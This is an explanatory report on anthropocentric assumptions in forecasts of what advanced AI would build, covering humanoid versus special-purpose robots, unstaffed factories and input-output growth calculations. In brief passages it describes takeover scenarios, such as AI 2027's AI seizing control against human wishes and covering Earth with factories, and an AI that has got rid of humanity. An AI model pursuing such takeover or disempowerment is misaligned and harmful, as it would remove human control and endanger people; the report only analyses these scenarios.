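# Anthropocentric assumptions in scenarios of what advanced AI would physically build

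## Scenarios of AI construction and what makes an assumption anthropocentric

Writers who forecast the effects of advanced artificial intelligence often describe what it would build, such as factories, robots, power plants and, eventually, structures around stars. An anthropocentric assumption is a feature that appears in such a forecast because humans need, use or value it, even though the forecaster gives no reason why anyone would still build it once machines do the work or set the goals. One example is a workers' canteen in a forecast of a mine where machines do every job.

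These descriptions come from three kinds of writing. Growth and industry forecasts estimate how fast production could expand. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US records of what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Takeover scenarios are narratives in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In one of them, AI 2027, machines cover prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Space futurism is about expansion beyond Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, estimates that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as collectors on Earth could. AI 2027 refers readers to the Forethought paper on how fast a robot economy would grow, so assumptions about factories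 can pass from one genre to another.

These scenarios all start from machines that can replace people at work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder describes it as a system you could give a task as you would a skilled employee, and expect a competent job. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group now expects the first steps toward superintelligence soon. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that, unless someone deliberately slows things down, 2027 will probably bring AI systems so good at research that a company would sooner lose its whole human research staff than lose those systems.

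An industrial explosion is rapid, compounding growth in physical production that begins once machines can build more machines without human labour. Today, a firm that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, and growth stalls. If AI-controlled robots can mine ore, make parts, assemble more robots and build more factories, that limit disappears and output can be used to expand capacity. This does not require superintelligence. Binder's calculation assumes no new technology, and the economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research alone might not.

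### The removal test

Human requirements are easy to miss because they are part of things that look purely industrial. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a technical series behind Binder's article, gives the example of a mining company that buys its workers lunch. The national accounts record the lunch as an input to ore production, alongside explosives and diesel. The same company may also build offices for its managers, run vehicles with driver cabs and keep a payroll system. A forecaster who treats the accounts as a list of what ore production requires will include all of these.

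One way to identify such features is to ask whether anyone or anything would still build each one if no human worked there, lived there or bought the output. "Removal test" is this report's own name for this question. The test needs all three conditions. If only the workers were gone, a block of flats would still have a function, because people would live in it. If the workers and residents were gone, a toy factory would still have one, because people would buy the toys.

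A feature that nobody would build under those conditions fails the test. Failing only makes it a candidate for the label "anthropocentric", since the forecaster may have given a reason for it. AI 2027, for example, ends with human-like creatures sitting in office-like rooms on an Earth without people, and explains that this satisfies some of the ruling AI's drives. Readers may doubt that explanation, but the scenario includes the offices deliberately.

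### Minds, owners and inherited designs

The concept closest to anthropocentrism is anthropomorphism, which means ascribing human motives, feelings or ways of thinking to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of predicting that AIs will resent having worked hard without pay and will take revenge. The mistake is to infer humanlike emotion from intelligence without an argument. The same mistake appears on old pulp magazine covers that show bug-eyed monsters carrying off beautiful women, presumably because the illustrators put themselves in the monster's place and found the woman attractive.

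The site pairs this with an opposite error, which it calls mechanomorphism: assuming that an AI, as a "mere machine", must be blind, rigid or incapable. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 he lost a match to it. Deep Blue had no intuition about pawns and used massive search to find moves that Kasparov thought only intuition could find. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a related error, "mechanistic chauvinism", which is the habit of dismissing a language model's way of solving a problem as not real competence because a human would do it differently. The paper also calls this bias anthropocentric, but it is about how people judge what a model can do.

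An anthropocentric assumption here is about what AI would build, and a forecaster can make one without being mistaken about AI minds. For example, a forecaster may insist that AI will be alien and indifferent to people, and still draw its factories with staircases. Conversely, someone may imagine a vengeful AI and say nothing about what it would build.

The difference matters for one popular objection to AI forecasts. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao argues that people who fear superintelligence attribute to machines "super" versions of traits they perceive in themselves, such as consciousness, intentionality and general intelligence, without a workable theory of any of them. Even if he is right, Binder's estimate would barely change, because it depends on machines doing certain jobs and on how much steel, power and equipment those jobs use, not on whether the machines are conscious.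 An estimate like that can still be wrong if it includes things only human workers need, such as canteens and driver's cabs, but Rao's argument does not address that kind of error.

A scenario in which people remain in charge needs no special justification for including houses, hospitals and restaurants. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the US and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back until 2040. Only 8% of Americans in the scenario do paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, but people still own and want things. Binder similarly writes that automated industry could produce homes as well as factories, and that robots could cook, clean and drive for people.

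Human control explains what gets built, though, much better than it explains how. If a family orders a house from a plant where nobody works, the plant doesn't need a locker room, just as it wouldn't if an AI had ordered the house for its own purposes. Forecasters who say "people will still be in charge" have therefore explained why AI would build houses, but not why an automated plant would have a locker room.

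Finally, a design can persist through path dependence, when existing tools, plants and standards make it the cheapest next step. Machines would start from human industry, with its door widths, pallet sizes and hand tools, and for a while it would be cheaper to build things that fit. This is a valid reason to expect a human feature to last, but it weakens with time, so a forecaster who relies on it should estimate how long it will hold. After an economy's stock of equipment has doubled five times, the original equipment makes up at most about 3% of the total. However, new equipment can keep an old standard for as long as switching costs more than it saves.

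Because reasons like these exist, calling an assumption anthropocentric does not show it to be false. If Anyone Builds It similarly separates an argument about AI minds from its conclusion. The site rejects the story in which AIs blindly carry out a task until humanity dies as a side effect, since a capable AI would understand what its operators meant, but it still holds that AI is likely to wipe out humanity. In the same way, a forecaster who fills future factories with humanoid robots merely because workers have always looked like that may be right, for reasons of cost that the forecaster never considered. It would also be a mistake, a counterpart of mechanomorphism, to infer that if machines run everything then nothing they build will look familiar, because roads, furnaces and pumps look the way they do mostly because of loads, heat and fluids.

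### Five cases

An office tower clearly fails the removal test. Its floors, lifts and windows keep people close together and comfortable, and software doing the same clerical work would run in a data centre. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* removes offices entirely from its accounts of an automated economy. Among its cuts for human presence, the largest saving of capital comes from offices, shops and similar commercial buildings. The author is more confident about these cuts than about any of the analysis's other adjustments. Office work is harder to classify. Part of what lawyers, accountants and managers do exists to deal with employees, but a firm run by AI would still need audits, a strategy and investment decisions. The analysis removes only a portion of these services, and the author admits that the portion is a crude estimate.

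A driver's cab fails the test, but the truck it belongs to passes, since ore still has to be moved. The same analysis therefore keeps vehicles and mobile machinery but takes 10% off their capital cost for cabs and dashboards. It also takes 10% off the cost of process buildings for their bathrooms, locker rooms and parking. The 10% is a rough figure applied uniformly, so a forklift and a giant mining truck get the same discount, although the seat and controls must be a much larger share of the forklift's cost. Applying the test only to whole trucks or factories would have missed these costs, because both have a use without people.

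A humanoid robot has no human needs of its own, but its shape suits a world that people laid out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts high demand for humanoids at first, because most equipment is designed for human labourers, and later a wide range of special-purpose forms, once it becomes cheaper to adapt the surroundings to the robot. Binder makes a similar point about tools. An AI agent that writes software does not type at a keyboard, and a robot's drill does not need a grip and a trigger when it could be mounted directly on the arm. The humanoid passes the removal test as long as the old doors and tools remain but fails it in a plant that machines laid out from scratch, so the result depends on the date of the forecast.

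Including solar farms in a scenario is not necessarily anthropocentric, since machines need electricity whoever owns them and sunlight is a large source of it. Choosing solar over coal, however, may be. Binder argues that coal and natural gas could power growth for a long time, and that their effect on the climate would limit their use before supplies did. An economy that declined to burn them would turn to solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and at today's costs would grow more slowly. A forecaster who predicts solar farms where coal would be cheaper may therefore be assuming, without noticing, that somebody still cares about the climate.

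Whether a space station needs a breathable atmosphere depends almost entirely on who it is built for. Air at sea-level pressure pushes outward on a hull with a force of about ten tonnes' weight per square metre, so holding it in takes a lot of structure, and its oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires. Machines might need some gas around them to carry off heat, but nitrogen would do. If people will live on the station, breathable air is the first requirement. If an AI builds it for computing or manufacturing and has no people to house, it is anthropocentric to assume that the station would have breathable air, airlocks, or the spin that imitates gravity for human bodies.

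### Kinds of assumption

The features that raise this problem fall into six kinds, according to what in human life they come from.

| Kind | What it comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily form | The hands, legs and reach of workers | Humanoid robots, tools with grips |
| Workplace needs | The presence, comfort and pay of staff | Offices, cabs, payroll systems |
| Lifetime and size | Prices in a slow-growing economy, and the scale of human users | Machines that last thirty years |
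| Consumer demand | Purchases by households | Shopping centres, plants for household goods |
| The drive to expand | Ambition and rivalry among people | An AI that builds without limit |
| Habitability | The air, temperature and climate that bodies tolerate | Breathable habitats, limits on burning coal |

Machine lifetime belongs in this list because a thirty-year machine is a sensible purchase in an economy whose growth depends on the supply of workers, even though durability does not serve the human body. At a real interest rate of about 5%, tying up money in a machine that lasts for decades costs less than replacing it often. In an economy that doubled every year, tying up that money would cost far more, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* concludes that builders would switch to cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

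Assuming that an AI would expand borders on anthropomorphism, because it is an assumption about what the AI would want. It is included here because it determines how much gets built, and a forecast of a billion factories depends on it more than on any detail of the factories. Expecting an AI to expand because conquerors do assumes a human motive, whereas the argument that more energy and material would help with almost any goal doesn't depend on anything human. Binder expects expansion because the countries and companies that control the machines would reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. Since he states this reason, the expansion in his forecast is not an anthropocentric assumption, but a forecaster could not apply that reason unchanged to a world in which those owners had lost control.

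A forecast's limit on growth can rest on an unstated assumption that Earth will stay habitable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. A forecaster who predicts that expansion would stop before that point because nobody would allow it is assuming that someone needs a cool planet and can enforce the limit. Electronics also fail when they get too hot, but at temperatures well above those that kill crops, so an economy of machines alone could grow larger before heat limited it.

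## Humanoid robots and workplaces designed for people

Forecasters who imagine machines replacing workers often give the machines a human shape, with two legs, two arms and two hands. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd (2025) measures demand for machine labour in humanoid robots. He expects the world to want about a billion of them a year once they can substitute for people at physical work. At that scale, he thinks, one could cost under $10,000 to make and less than $1 an hour to run.

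Factories have so far mostly bought robots that are not humanoid. They installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million, according to the International Federation of Robotics's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Most industrial robots in China are fixed machines that do one job, according to *Embodied AI* (2026) from MERICS, a German institute that studies China. China makes about 90% of the world's humanoids, and in 2025 it made 12,800 of them, compared with 556,000 industrial robots.

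Production of humanoid robots is rising fast. Tesla has begun making its Optimus robot in California and may ship it to customers in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The warehouse operator GXO could take up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). Makers shipped more than 38,000 worldwide in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count relayed by HumanoidMegaHub, but theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the recent growth. Looking human is presumably part of what theme park customers pay for, so sales to theme parks are no reason to expect the same shape in work that customers don't see.

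### The case for legs and hands

A humanoid can take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace. Stairs, ladders, valves, hand tools and waist-high benches suit a body of roughly human size and reach. One design could also do many jobs, so its makers could produce it in large numbers, whereas a machine for a single task needs its own engineering and has fewer buyers.

The other argument is that humanoids can learn from recordings of people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robotics company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour. This is strong evidence that the dataset helps, but Figure did not compare humanoids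 with robots of other shapes. Binder points out that machines with ordinary cameras and simple grippers already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes after training on recordings of people operating them remotely. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's humanoids will learn real dexterity from such methods. People handle things largely by touch, using some 17,000 receptors in the skin of the hand, and video does not record touch.

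### The case against

Many manual jobs can be done with something much simpler than a human hand. Some amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. In factories, automatic screwdriving stations detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning, and taping heads keep the tape at a set tension. A person typically still feeds parts to these machines, but that takes only coarse handling, and the machines do the skilled part of the job.

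Driving is the clearest case. To automate a delivery truck with a humanoid, a firm would have to keep the cab and buy an expensive robot with legs to work the pedals. A driverless truck needs sensors, a computer and a connection to the steering and brakes. The humanoid makes sense only if the firm wants to automate an old truck without modifying it, or needs the robot to carry parcels to the door as well as drive. Even for carrying parcels, a small wheeled robot kept in the back of a driverless truck might be cheaper.

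### Binder's payback sum

Binder nevertheless uses a humanoid to work out what machine labour would cost. He supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself after 1,000 hours of work. A robot working around the clock would reach that point in about six weeks and do roughly $260,000 worth of work in a year.

The six-week payback time is sensitive to all three assumptions. A $100,000 robot would take 20 weeks to pay for itself, and a $30,000 robot that worked a single 40-hour shift each week would take 25. MERICS reports that the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". At that speed, payback would take 12 weeks. With the high price, short week and slow pace combined, it would take more than three years.

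In China today, a humanoid robot that replaced one worker would take roughly four to six years to pay for itself. This is based on an average price of 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, given by MERICS, and a labor cost of 80,000 yuan per worker a year, which the brokerage Guotai Securities assumes. Binder's figure of six weeks is for a cheaper robot controlled by an AI that can do what a person can. Current prices therefore do not refute it, but no robot now on sale fits that description.

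*The AI industrial explosion part 1*, which opens the technical series behind Binder's article, uses humanoids as a "conservative lower bound". Human workers already show that a body of this shape, under competent control, can do the physical jobs in the economy. Binder can therefore estimate the cost of replacing all of them without working out the best machine for each job. If driverless trucks or fixed arms do some of the work more cheaply, the economy grows faster than he calculates. Robots are also such a small part of the total cost that making them ten times as expensive changes his growth estimate only modestly. Reading the humanoid as his prediction gives the wrong picture of the factory but doesn't invalidate the growth estimate, provided that capable humanoids can be built.

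### Which jobs need a body

Binder expects a workforce of factory robot arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and large and small mobile platforms with arms or grippers. Part 5 of the series covers what these machines would have to do. It starts from an economy that mainly makes machinery, materials and energy, so waiters, teachers and doctors are excluded. It then uses O*NET, a US database of occupations, to divide the remaining jobs into tasks.

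| Kind of task | Share of labour | Likely replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible to do remotely | Just over half | Software |
| Operating vehicles and machines | 6% | Sensors and controls on the machine itself |
| Inspecting, measuring, reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, with drones or four-legged robots where needed |
| Moving about and handling things | 33% | Arms, grippers, mobile machines and some humanoids |

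About half of the manual work in the last row is in factories, where arms could stand at fixed stations while conveyors and wheeled robots carry parts between them. Another 32% is outdoor work such as construction. No general construction robot is on sale, but one could be built from existing parts, for example a boom lift with robot arms in place of the workers' basket. The remaining 18% is installation, maintenance and repair, for which the series does favour "somewhat-humanoid" bodies, because breakdowns happen in cramped places that engineers laid out for human arms. This work is the best case for humanoids, but it makes up only about 6% of all the labour that machines would have to take over.

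A few tasks are probably beyond every robot body available now. No machine can route a complete set of cables through a vehicle or appliance, because cables move unpredictably. Another such task is finding a connector behind a panel by feel, which repairers often have to do. Binder guesses that such tasks make up a few percent of the total. Designers of new equipment could avoid many of them by running cables where a machine can reach and by using modules that slide onto locating pins. One robot could then swap the whole module, and another could repair it on a bench.

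### How fast each shape could be produced

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that production doubles about every three years on average across five forms of robot, with very large differences between them.

| Form | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | About 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | About 81,000 | 10 months |
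| Robotic arms | About 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | About 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | About 16 million | About 2.7 years |

Humanoids are the fastest-growing category, but from a tiny base, and most buyers in the period wanted them for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more. Firms buy quadrupeds to inspect and guard sites, and Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of an entry-level one to about $1,600. Denain and Rivière expect that quadruped production would double every five to eight months if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They base this estimate on how quickly factories expanded output of tanks, aircraft and drones in wartime.

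Human shape also creates a supply problem. An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, so each major joint needs a reducer, a precision gear unit that trades speed for force. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Planetary reducers carry the load in the thighs. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, and a humanoid in Epoch's costing uses six, which caps output at roughly 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry gets any. Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, impose the same cap, since the world makes 2 million a year and each robot uses four.

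The supply of reducers caps humanoid production at about thirty times the output of 2025, but the cap will rise because making reducers does not require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surges at the end of 2027, 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Their estimates leave out robots that build robots, which would eventually speed up production. More human-like hands would slow it, since Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and the number of reducers per robot could triple if other makers followed. Drones need no such joints and could reach 100 to 200 million a year on the same schedule. A sudden demand for machine labour would therefore push buyers toward simpler bodies wherever those can do the job.

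### Factories that already run without staff

Manufacturers have tried since the 1980s to run "lights-out" plants, which keep producing with nobody on the floor. *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?* (Singh, 2026) reports that they succeed mainly with long runs of similar parts. A cell that machines the same part for weeks can run unattended overnight with pallet changers, robot loaders and sensors that track tool wear. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* reports that the engine maker MTU has an airfoil line that runs by itself for up to 66 hours.

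*探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), an article on "dark factories" for the state news agency Xinhua, describes automated equipment that is not shaped like a person. At Shenyang Machine Tool in China, driverless carts bring workpieces at ten at night to more than a dozen large machining centres, and mechanical arms clamp them in place. One worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand. At an ore-processing plant, robots inspect and clean while the staff control everything from a room two kilometres away. AI also watches key areas at Shenyang for open flames and people smoking, so people evidently still go in.

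Xiaomi's phone production in Beijing has a reputation for running without workers, but it still employs people. Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, describes the company's Changping factory as 100% automated in key stages. Schmidt, who toured a Beijing line at Xiaomi's invitation, reports a figure of 81% in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*. The line makes 600 phones an hour with 220 employees, while a conventional one makes 300 with 450, so it uses about three quarters less labour per phone. Some of the employees clean camera lenses under a microscope, and technicians step in when the system raises an alarm. The 220 employees still need doors, toilets and somewhere to eat.

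Elsewhere, people still do the maintenance and the assembly that involves cables, tubes and packaging. Many plants have software that predicts breakdowns but cannot act on its predictions, so, as Singh notes, someone has to be on duty to read them. Ordinary factories are much further from running without people. A Siemens board member put factory automation at 30% to 40% in October 2026 and thought AI could raise it to 70% or 80%, according to EconoTimes' *Siemens Executive Sees AI Raising Factory Automation to 80%* (2026).

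### Two designs that did not start from a worker

Engineers asked what machines would look like without human staff long before today's humanoid robots. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, outlined a lunar factory that could build a copy of itself. Rockets would deliver a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Some robots would melt lunar soil into basalt slabs for a floor, others would dig up more soil, and a chemical plant would separate it into materials for the fabrication and assembly sections. The layout followed the path from soil to finished machine. Much of the equipment, such as the diggers, casting equipment and machine tools, was still recognisably industrial because the team was adapting methods it knew to work.

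The roboticist Hans Moravec went further in *Mind Children* (1988) with his "bush robot". Its trunk divides into branches, which keep dividing into thinner ones, down to microscopic fingers. If every branch split into three, twenty rounds of splitting would produce about 3.5 billion tips. The robot could walk on its larger branches while the smallest ones handled parts too small for a human hand to feel. A human arm also branches once, into five fingers, so Moravec arguably extended the hand more than he abandoned it. Nobody has built either design, and the bush robot needs tiny joints and motors that nobody yet knows how to make in such numbers. Both designs are still evidence for forecasters that competent engineers who start from the task can end up with something very unlike a mechanical worker.

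### How long human-shaped workplaces could last

Buildings will keep their human dimensions longer than equipment will. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* draws on US accounts that depreciate equipment at 10% to 20% a year and structures at 2% to 4%. At those rates, equipment loses half its value in three to seven years, and buildings in 17 to 34. Benches and hand tools could disappear within a decade, while staircases could remain for a generation.

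Rapid growth would make old buildings a small share of the total much sooner than slow growth would, but not at first. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, and he thinks factories might even hire more people during the boom. Those people would work in new plants as well as old ones. Builders in a hurry would also reuse existing buildings. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting a Western car plant takes six to ten months, while a new factory takes two years or more. Tesla is converting an old car plant to make Optimus.

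A plant with five workers needs lighting, safe walkways and breathable air almost as much as a plant with five hundred, and its owner can leave them out only when nobody has to enter, even for repairs. If people are still needed for cable routing and blind repairs, the tasks hardest for robots, whole buildings might have to stay habitable for a few percent of the work. A reasonable guess is that most industrial workplaces would still suit a human body five to ten years after machines became able to do nearly all the work in them, and that some old buildings would for decades. Homes would keep their stairs and door handles as long as people lived there, so household robots would have to be able to use them.

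## How fast an economy without workers could reproduce itself

If factories keep their toilets, lighting and office blocks for years after machines take over the work, the economy will grow more slowly than it could. Calculating the difference requires listing everything production uses and removing whatever serves only the staff. Governments already publish most of that list in input-output tables.

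An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. It lists electricity, ore and machining under aluminium smelting, for example, and aluminium under aircraft manufacturing. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau now surveys businesses every five years for the tables, which take so long to assemble that the latest full set covers 2017. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. The entries are in dollars, but Binder considers them detailed enough to closely track physical quantities such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours.

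Leontief's success with steel shows that the proportions between industries can hold steady for five years in an ordinary economy. It is weaker evidence about an economy that changes its size and make-up as fast as the one Binder describes.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could expand if it made everything it needed, including its workers. Some of each year's output goes back into production, as steel goes into cars, and some replaces worn-out equipment. The rest can become new capacity. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate the economy can grow at, with given production methods, if all of the rest is used this way.

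In symbols, let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Table A gives the goods that each dollar of output uses up, table D gives the goods that replace worn-out capital, and table B gives the stock of capital that each dollar of yearly output requires. With no consumption and no foreign trade,

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt)

In steady growth every industry expands at the same rate g, so dx/dt equals gx. Rearranging gives

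(I − A − D)x = gBx

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. A usable solution must give every industry a positive output, since nobody can run a steel mill backwards. If all the industries depend on one another, only one value of g allows that, and it is the von Neumann rate. (For readers who know linear algebra, 1/g is the largest eigenvalue of (I − A − D)⁻¹B.) In an economy with a single product, the tables shrink to three numbers, and g = (1 − a − d)/b. Growth is the share of output left over, divided by the capital that each dollar of yearly output requires.

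Suppose, using invented numbers, that each $1 of yearly output requires $0.70 of capital, including $0.10 of offices. The offices are human-serving capital, meaning buildings and equipment in a production sector that exist only because people work there. Producing that $1 also costs $0.50 in inputs and wear, including $0.05 for staff services such as payroll and canteens. That leaves $0.50 to invest. Every $0.70 invested adds another $1 of yearly output, so the economy grows at 0.50/0.70, or 0.71 a year. Dividing 0.69 by that rate gives a doubling time of 11.6 months.

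| What the economy pays for | Left to invest | Capital required | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $0.50 | $0.70 | 0.71 | 11.6 months |
| No staff services | $0.55 | $0.70 | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| No offices | $0.50 | $0.60 | 0.83 | 10.0 months |
| Neither | $0.55 | $0.60 | 0.92 | 9.1 months |

Offices are a seventh of the capital in this example, and staff services are a tenth of the running costs. Removing both raises growth by 28%, because the economy has more to invest and gets more capacity for each dollar invested.

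### Growth with today's methods

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of his technical series, Binder ran this calculation for 398 US industries. If labour were free and plants operated as they do now, the economy would grow at 0.61 a year. If all plants ran around the clock, with realistic stops for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, the rate would be 0.85. He calls this emergency utilisation, because it resembles wartime mobilisation. With no stops, the rate would be 1.38. He expects an automated economy to grow at a rate between 0.85 and 1.38.

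Human shifts account for only a small part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.85, even though idle nights seem like an obvious result of people needing sleep. Plants that kept their existing shifts but stopped leaving machines idle during them would already reach 0.77.

The fast-growing economy would also have a different mix of output. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from under 5% to nearly 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Robots would make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%.

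Labour would not be free, because the economy would have to build the robots and computers that replace workers. Binder puts the price of a robot at $30,000 and uses an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second could match a human brain. At that rate, one server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre's building, power and cooling, provides enough computing to replace more than a hundred workers. Including these costs lowers growth at emergency utilisation from 0.85 to 0.79. However, the plausible range for the brain estimate spans four orders of magnitude. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, growth falls to 0.46 and the economy takes a year and a half to double. That is still extremely fast by today's standards, but the reduction in growth is larger than offices are likely to cause.

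Rapid growth would also force miners into poorer deposits. Over the first several doublings, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines might need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and iron mines about one and a half times. Because mining is a small part of the economy, this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculated that extracting today's quantities of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the whole economy, though he expected users to economise as the price rose. Oil is a more serious limit. With present methods, building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.58.

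Construction delays also slow growth, because a half-built factory has already used steel and concrete but produces nothing yet. If capital could grow at rate r without delays, and each new unit takes T years to start work, the actual rate g satisfies g = r × e^(−gT). A half-year delay would cut growth in the invented economy from 0.71 to 0.54 with its offices, and from 0.92 to 0.66 without them. The gain from removing offices and staff services would shrink from 28% to 21%. Delays reduce the gain from every other improvement too, and when they are long compared with the doubling time, more efficient capital hardly helps.

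Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders commit materials gradually. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines these effects, using delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings.

| Costs included | Current operation | Emergency utilisation | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|
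| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The headline figure of roughly a year comes from the last row, which gives doubling times of 14 months at emergency utilisation and nine months with no stops. That figure is based on the owners reinvesting all the output, and growth would be slower if they consumed part of it.

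### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy could not grow at anything like these rates as soon as AGI arrived, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too little of what is needed to make machines. Binder modelled the shift in production with a simplified 71-sector version of the tables, holding consumption at its present level so that nobody became poorer.

In that model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because they make up so little of today's economy that plenty of capacity can be diverted to them from elsewhere. Electricity takes longer because it is a larger part of the economy, which leaves less capacity to divert, and because power stations need a lot of capital. If every plant ran around the clock and new ones worked immediately, energy output would double in 2.4 years. Realistic construction delays raise that to about four years.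 The next doubling takes only about two years, because by then the economy consists largely of the industries that growth requires.

The result does not depend much on who starts the process or how much they invest. About 13% of US GDP goes into physical capital. In a simpler version of the model, investing all of that in an automated sector that reinvests its whole output would double the economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1% of GDP would still double it in about twelve, because compounding makes up for most of the difference in initial investment.

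What a planner should build first also depends little on what it finally wants. According to the turnpike theorem in economics, a planner who looks far enough ahead should first steer the economy toward its fastest-growing mix of industries and switch to the goods it wants only near the end, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway. An economy run for people and one run by an AI with an alien purpose could therefore look very similar for years, full of steelworks and machine shops. A forecaster who predicts that mix doesn't have to assume anything about human tastes, so long as whoever is in charge is patient.

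Tearing down human buildings for parts would not help much either. The US has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and hospitals. Binder's model lets the planner demolish these buildings and reuse the components, but this saves a few months at most, even with unrealistically good recovery. Housing is of little use for building factories. People are also still using most of these buildings, though an AI that had got rid of humanity would not face that constraint.

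### Removing offices and staff services

All of these figures are based on 2017 production methods, which, as Binder points out, were designed for human workers paid human wages. In the third part of his series, he removed what only the workers needed and left the methods otherwise unchanged.

The cut raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year (29%) and shortens the doubling time from 12.2 months to 9.5. Both growth rates assume priced labour, emergency utilisation and the same short delays. Those delays use the fastest building times demonstrated, including time for concrete to cure, and allow no time for permits. The 0.68 is higher than the 0.59 in the previous table mainly because it leaves out the rising cost of mining and energy.

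Removing offices saves the most in both capital and running costs, partly because the calculation removes them entirely, whereas it removes only the cab from a truck. Factories, offices and other non-residential structures are also a large part of what a growing economy has to build, with about 36% of the weight given to capital in the calculation. They take longer to build than most machines, so money invested in them takes longer to produce anything. Many firms rent their offices, so office space also counts as a running cost. After office rent, the largest saving in running costs comes from management and administrative services that exist to coordinate employees.

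Binder tested three other changes. The first is better management. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread between good and bad plants to things AI could fix, like management practices and worker education, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. Closing the fixable part speeds up growth only a little. The second change is to use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost roughly 8% of a human wage. The third is to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With all four changes, growth reaches 1.28 a year, or 1.41 on more aggressive assumptions about equipment.

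### Why the methods of 1947 grow faster

An automated economy could grow more slowly with newer production methods than with older ones. Binder calculated the von Neumann rate from older US tables and found that, with free labour, it has fallen by more than half since 1947. It falls by a similar amount if one first removes the items that serve humans from each year's table.

The reason is that manufacturers spent those seventy years replacing workers with machines. Suppose a 1947 steel mill needs fifty workers, while a 2017 mill needs five but uses far more machinery per tonne of steel. The newer mill is better for an owner who pays American wages, but if robots are cheap and machinery limits growth, the older one is better because the same investment produces more steel.

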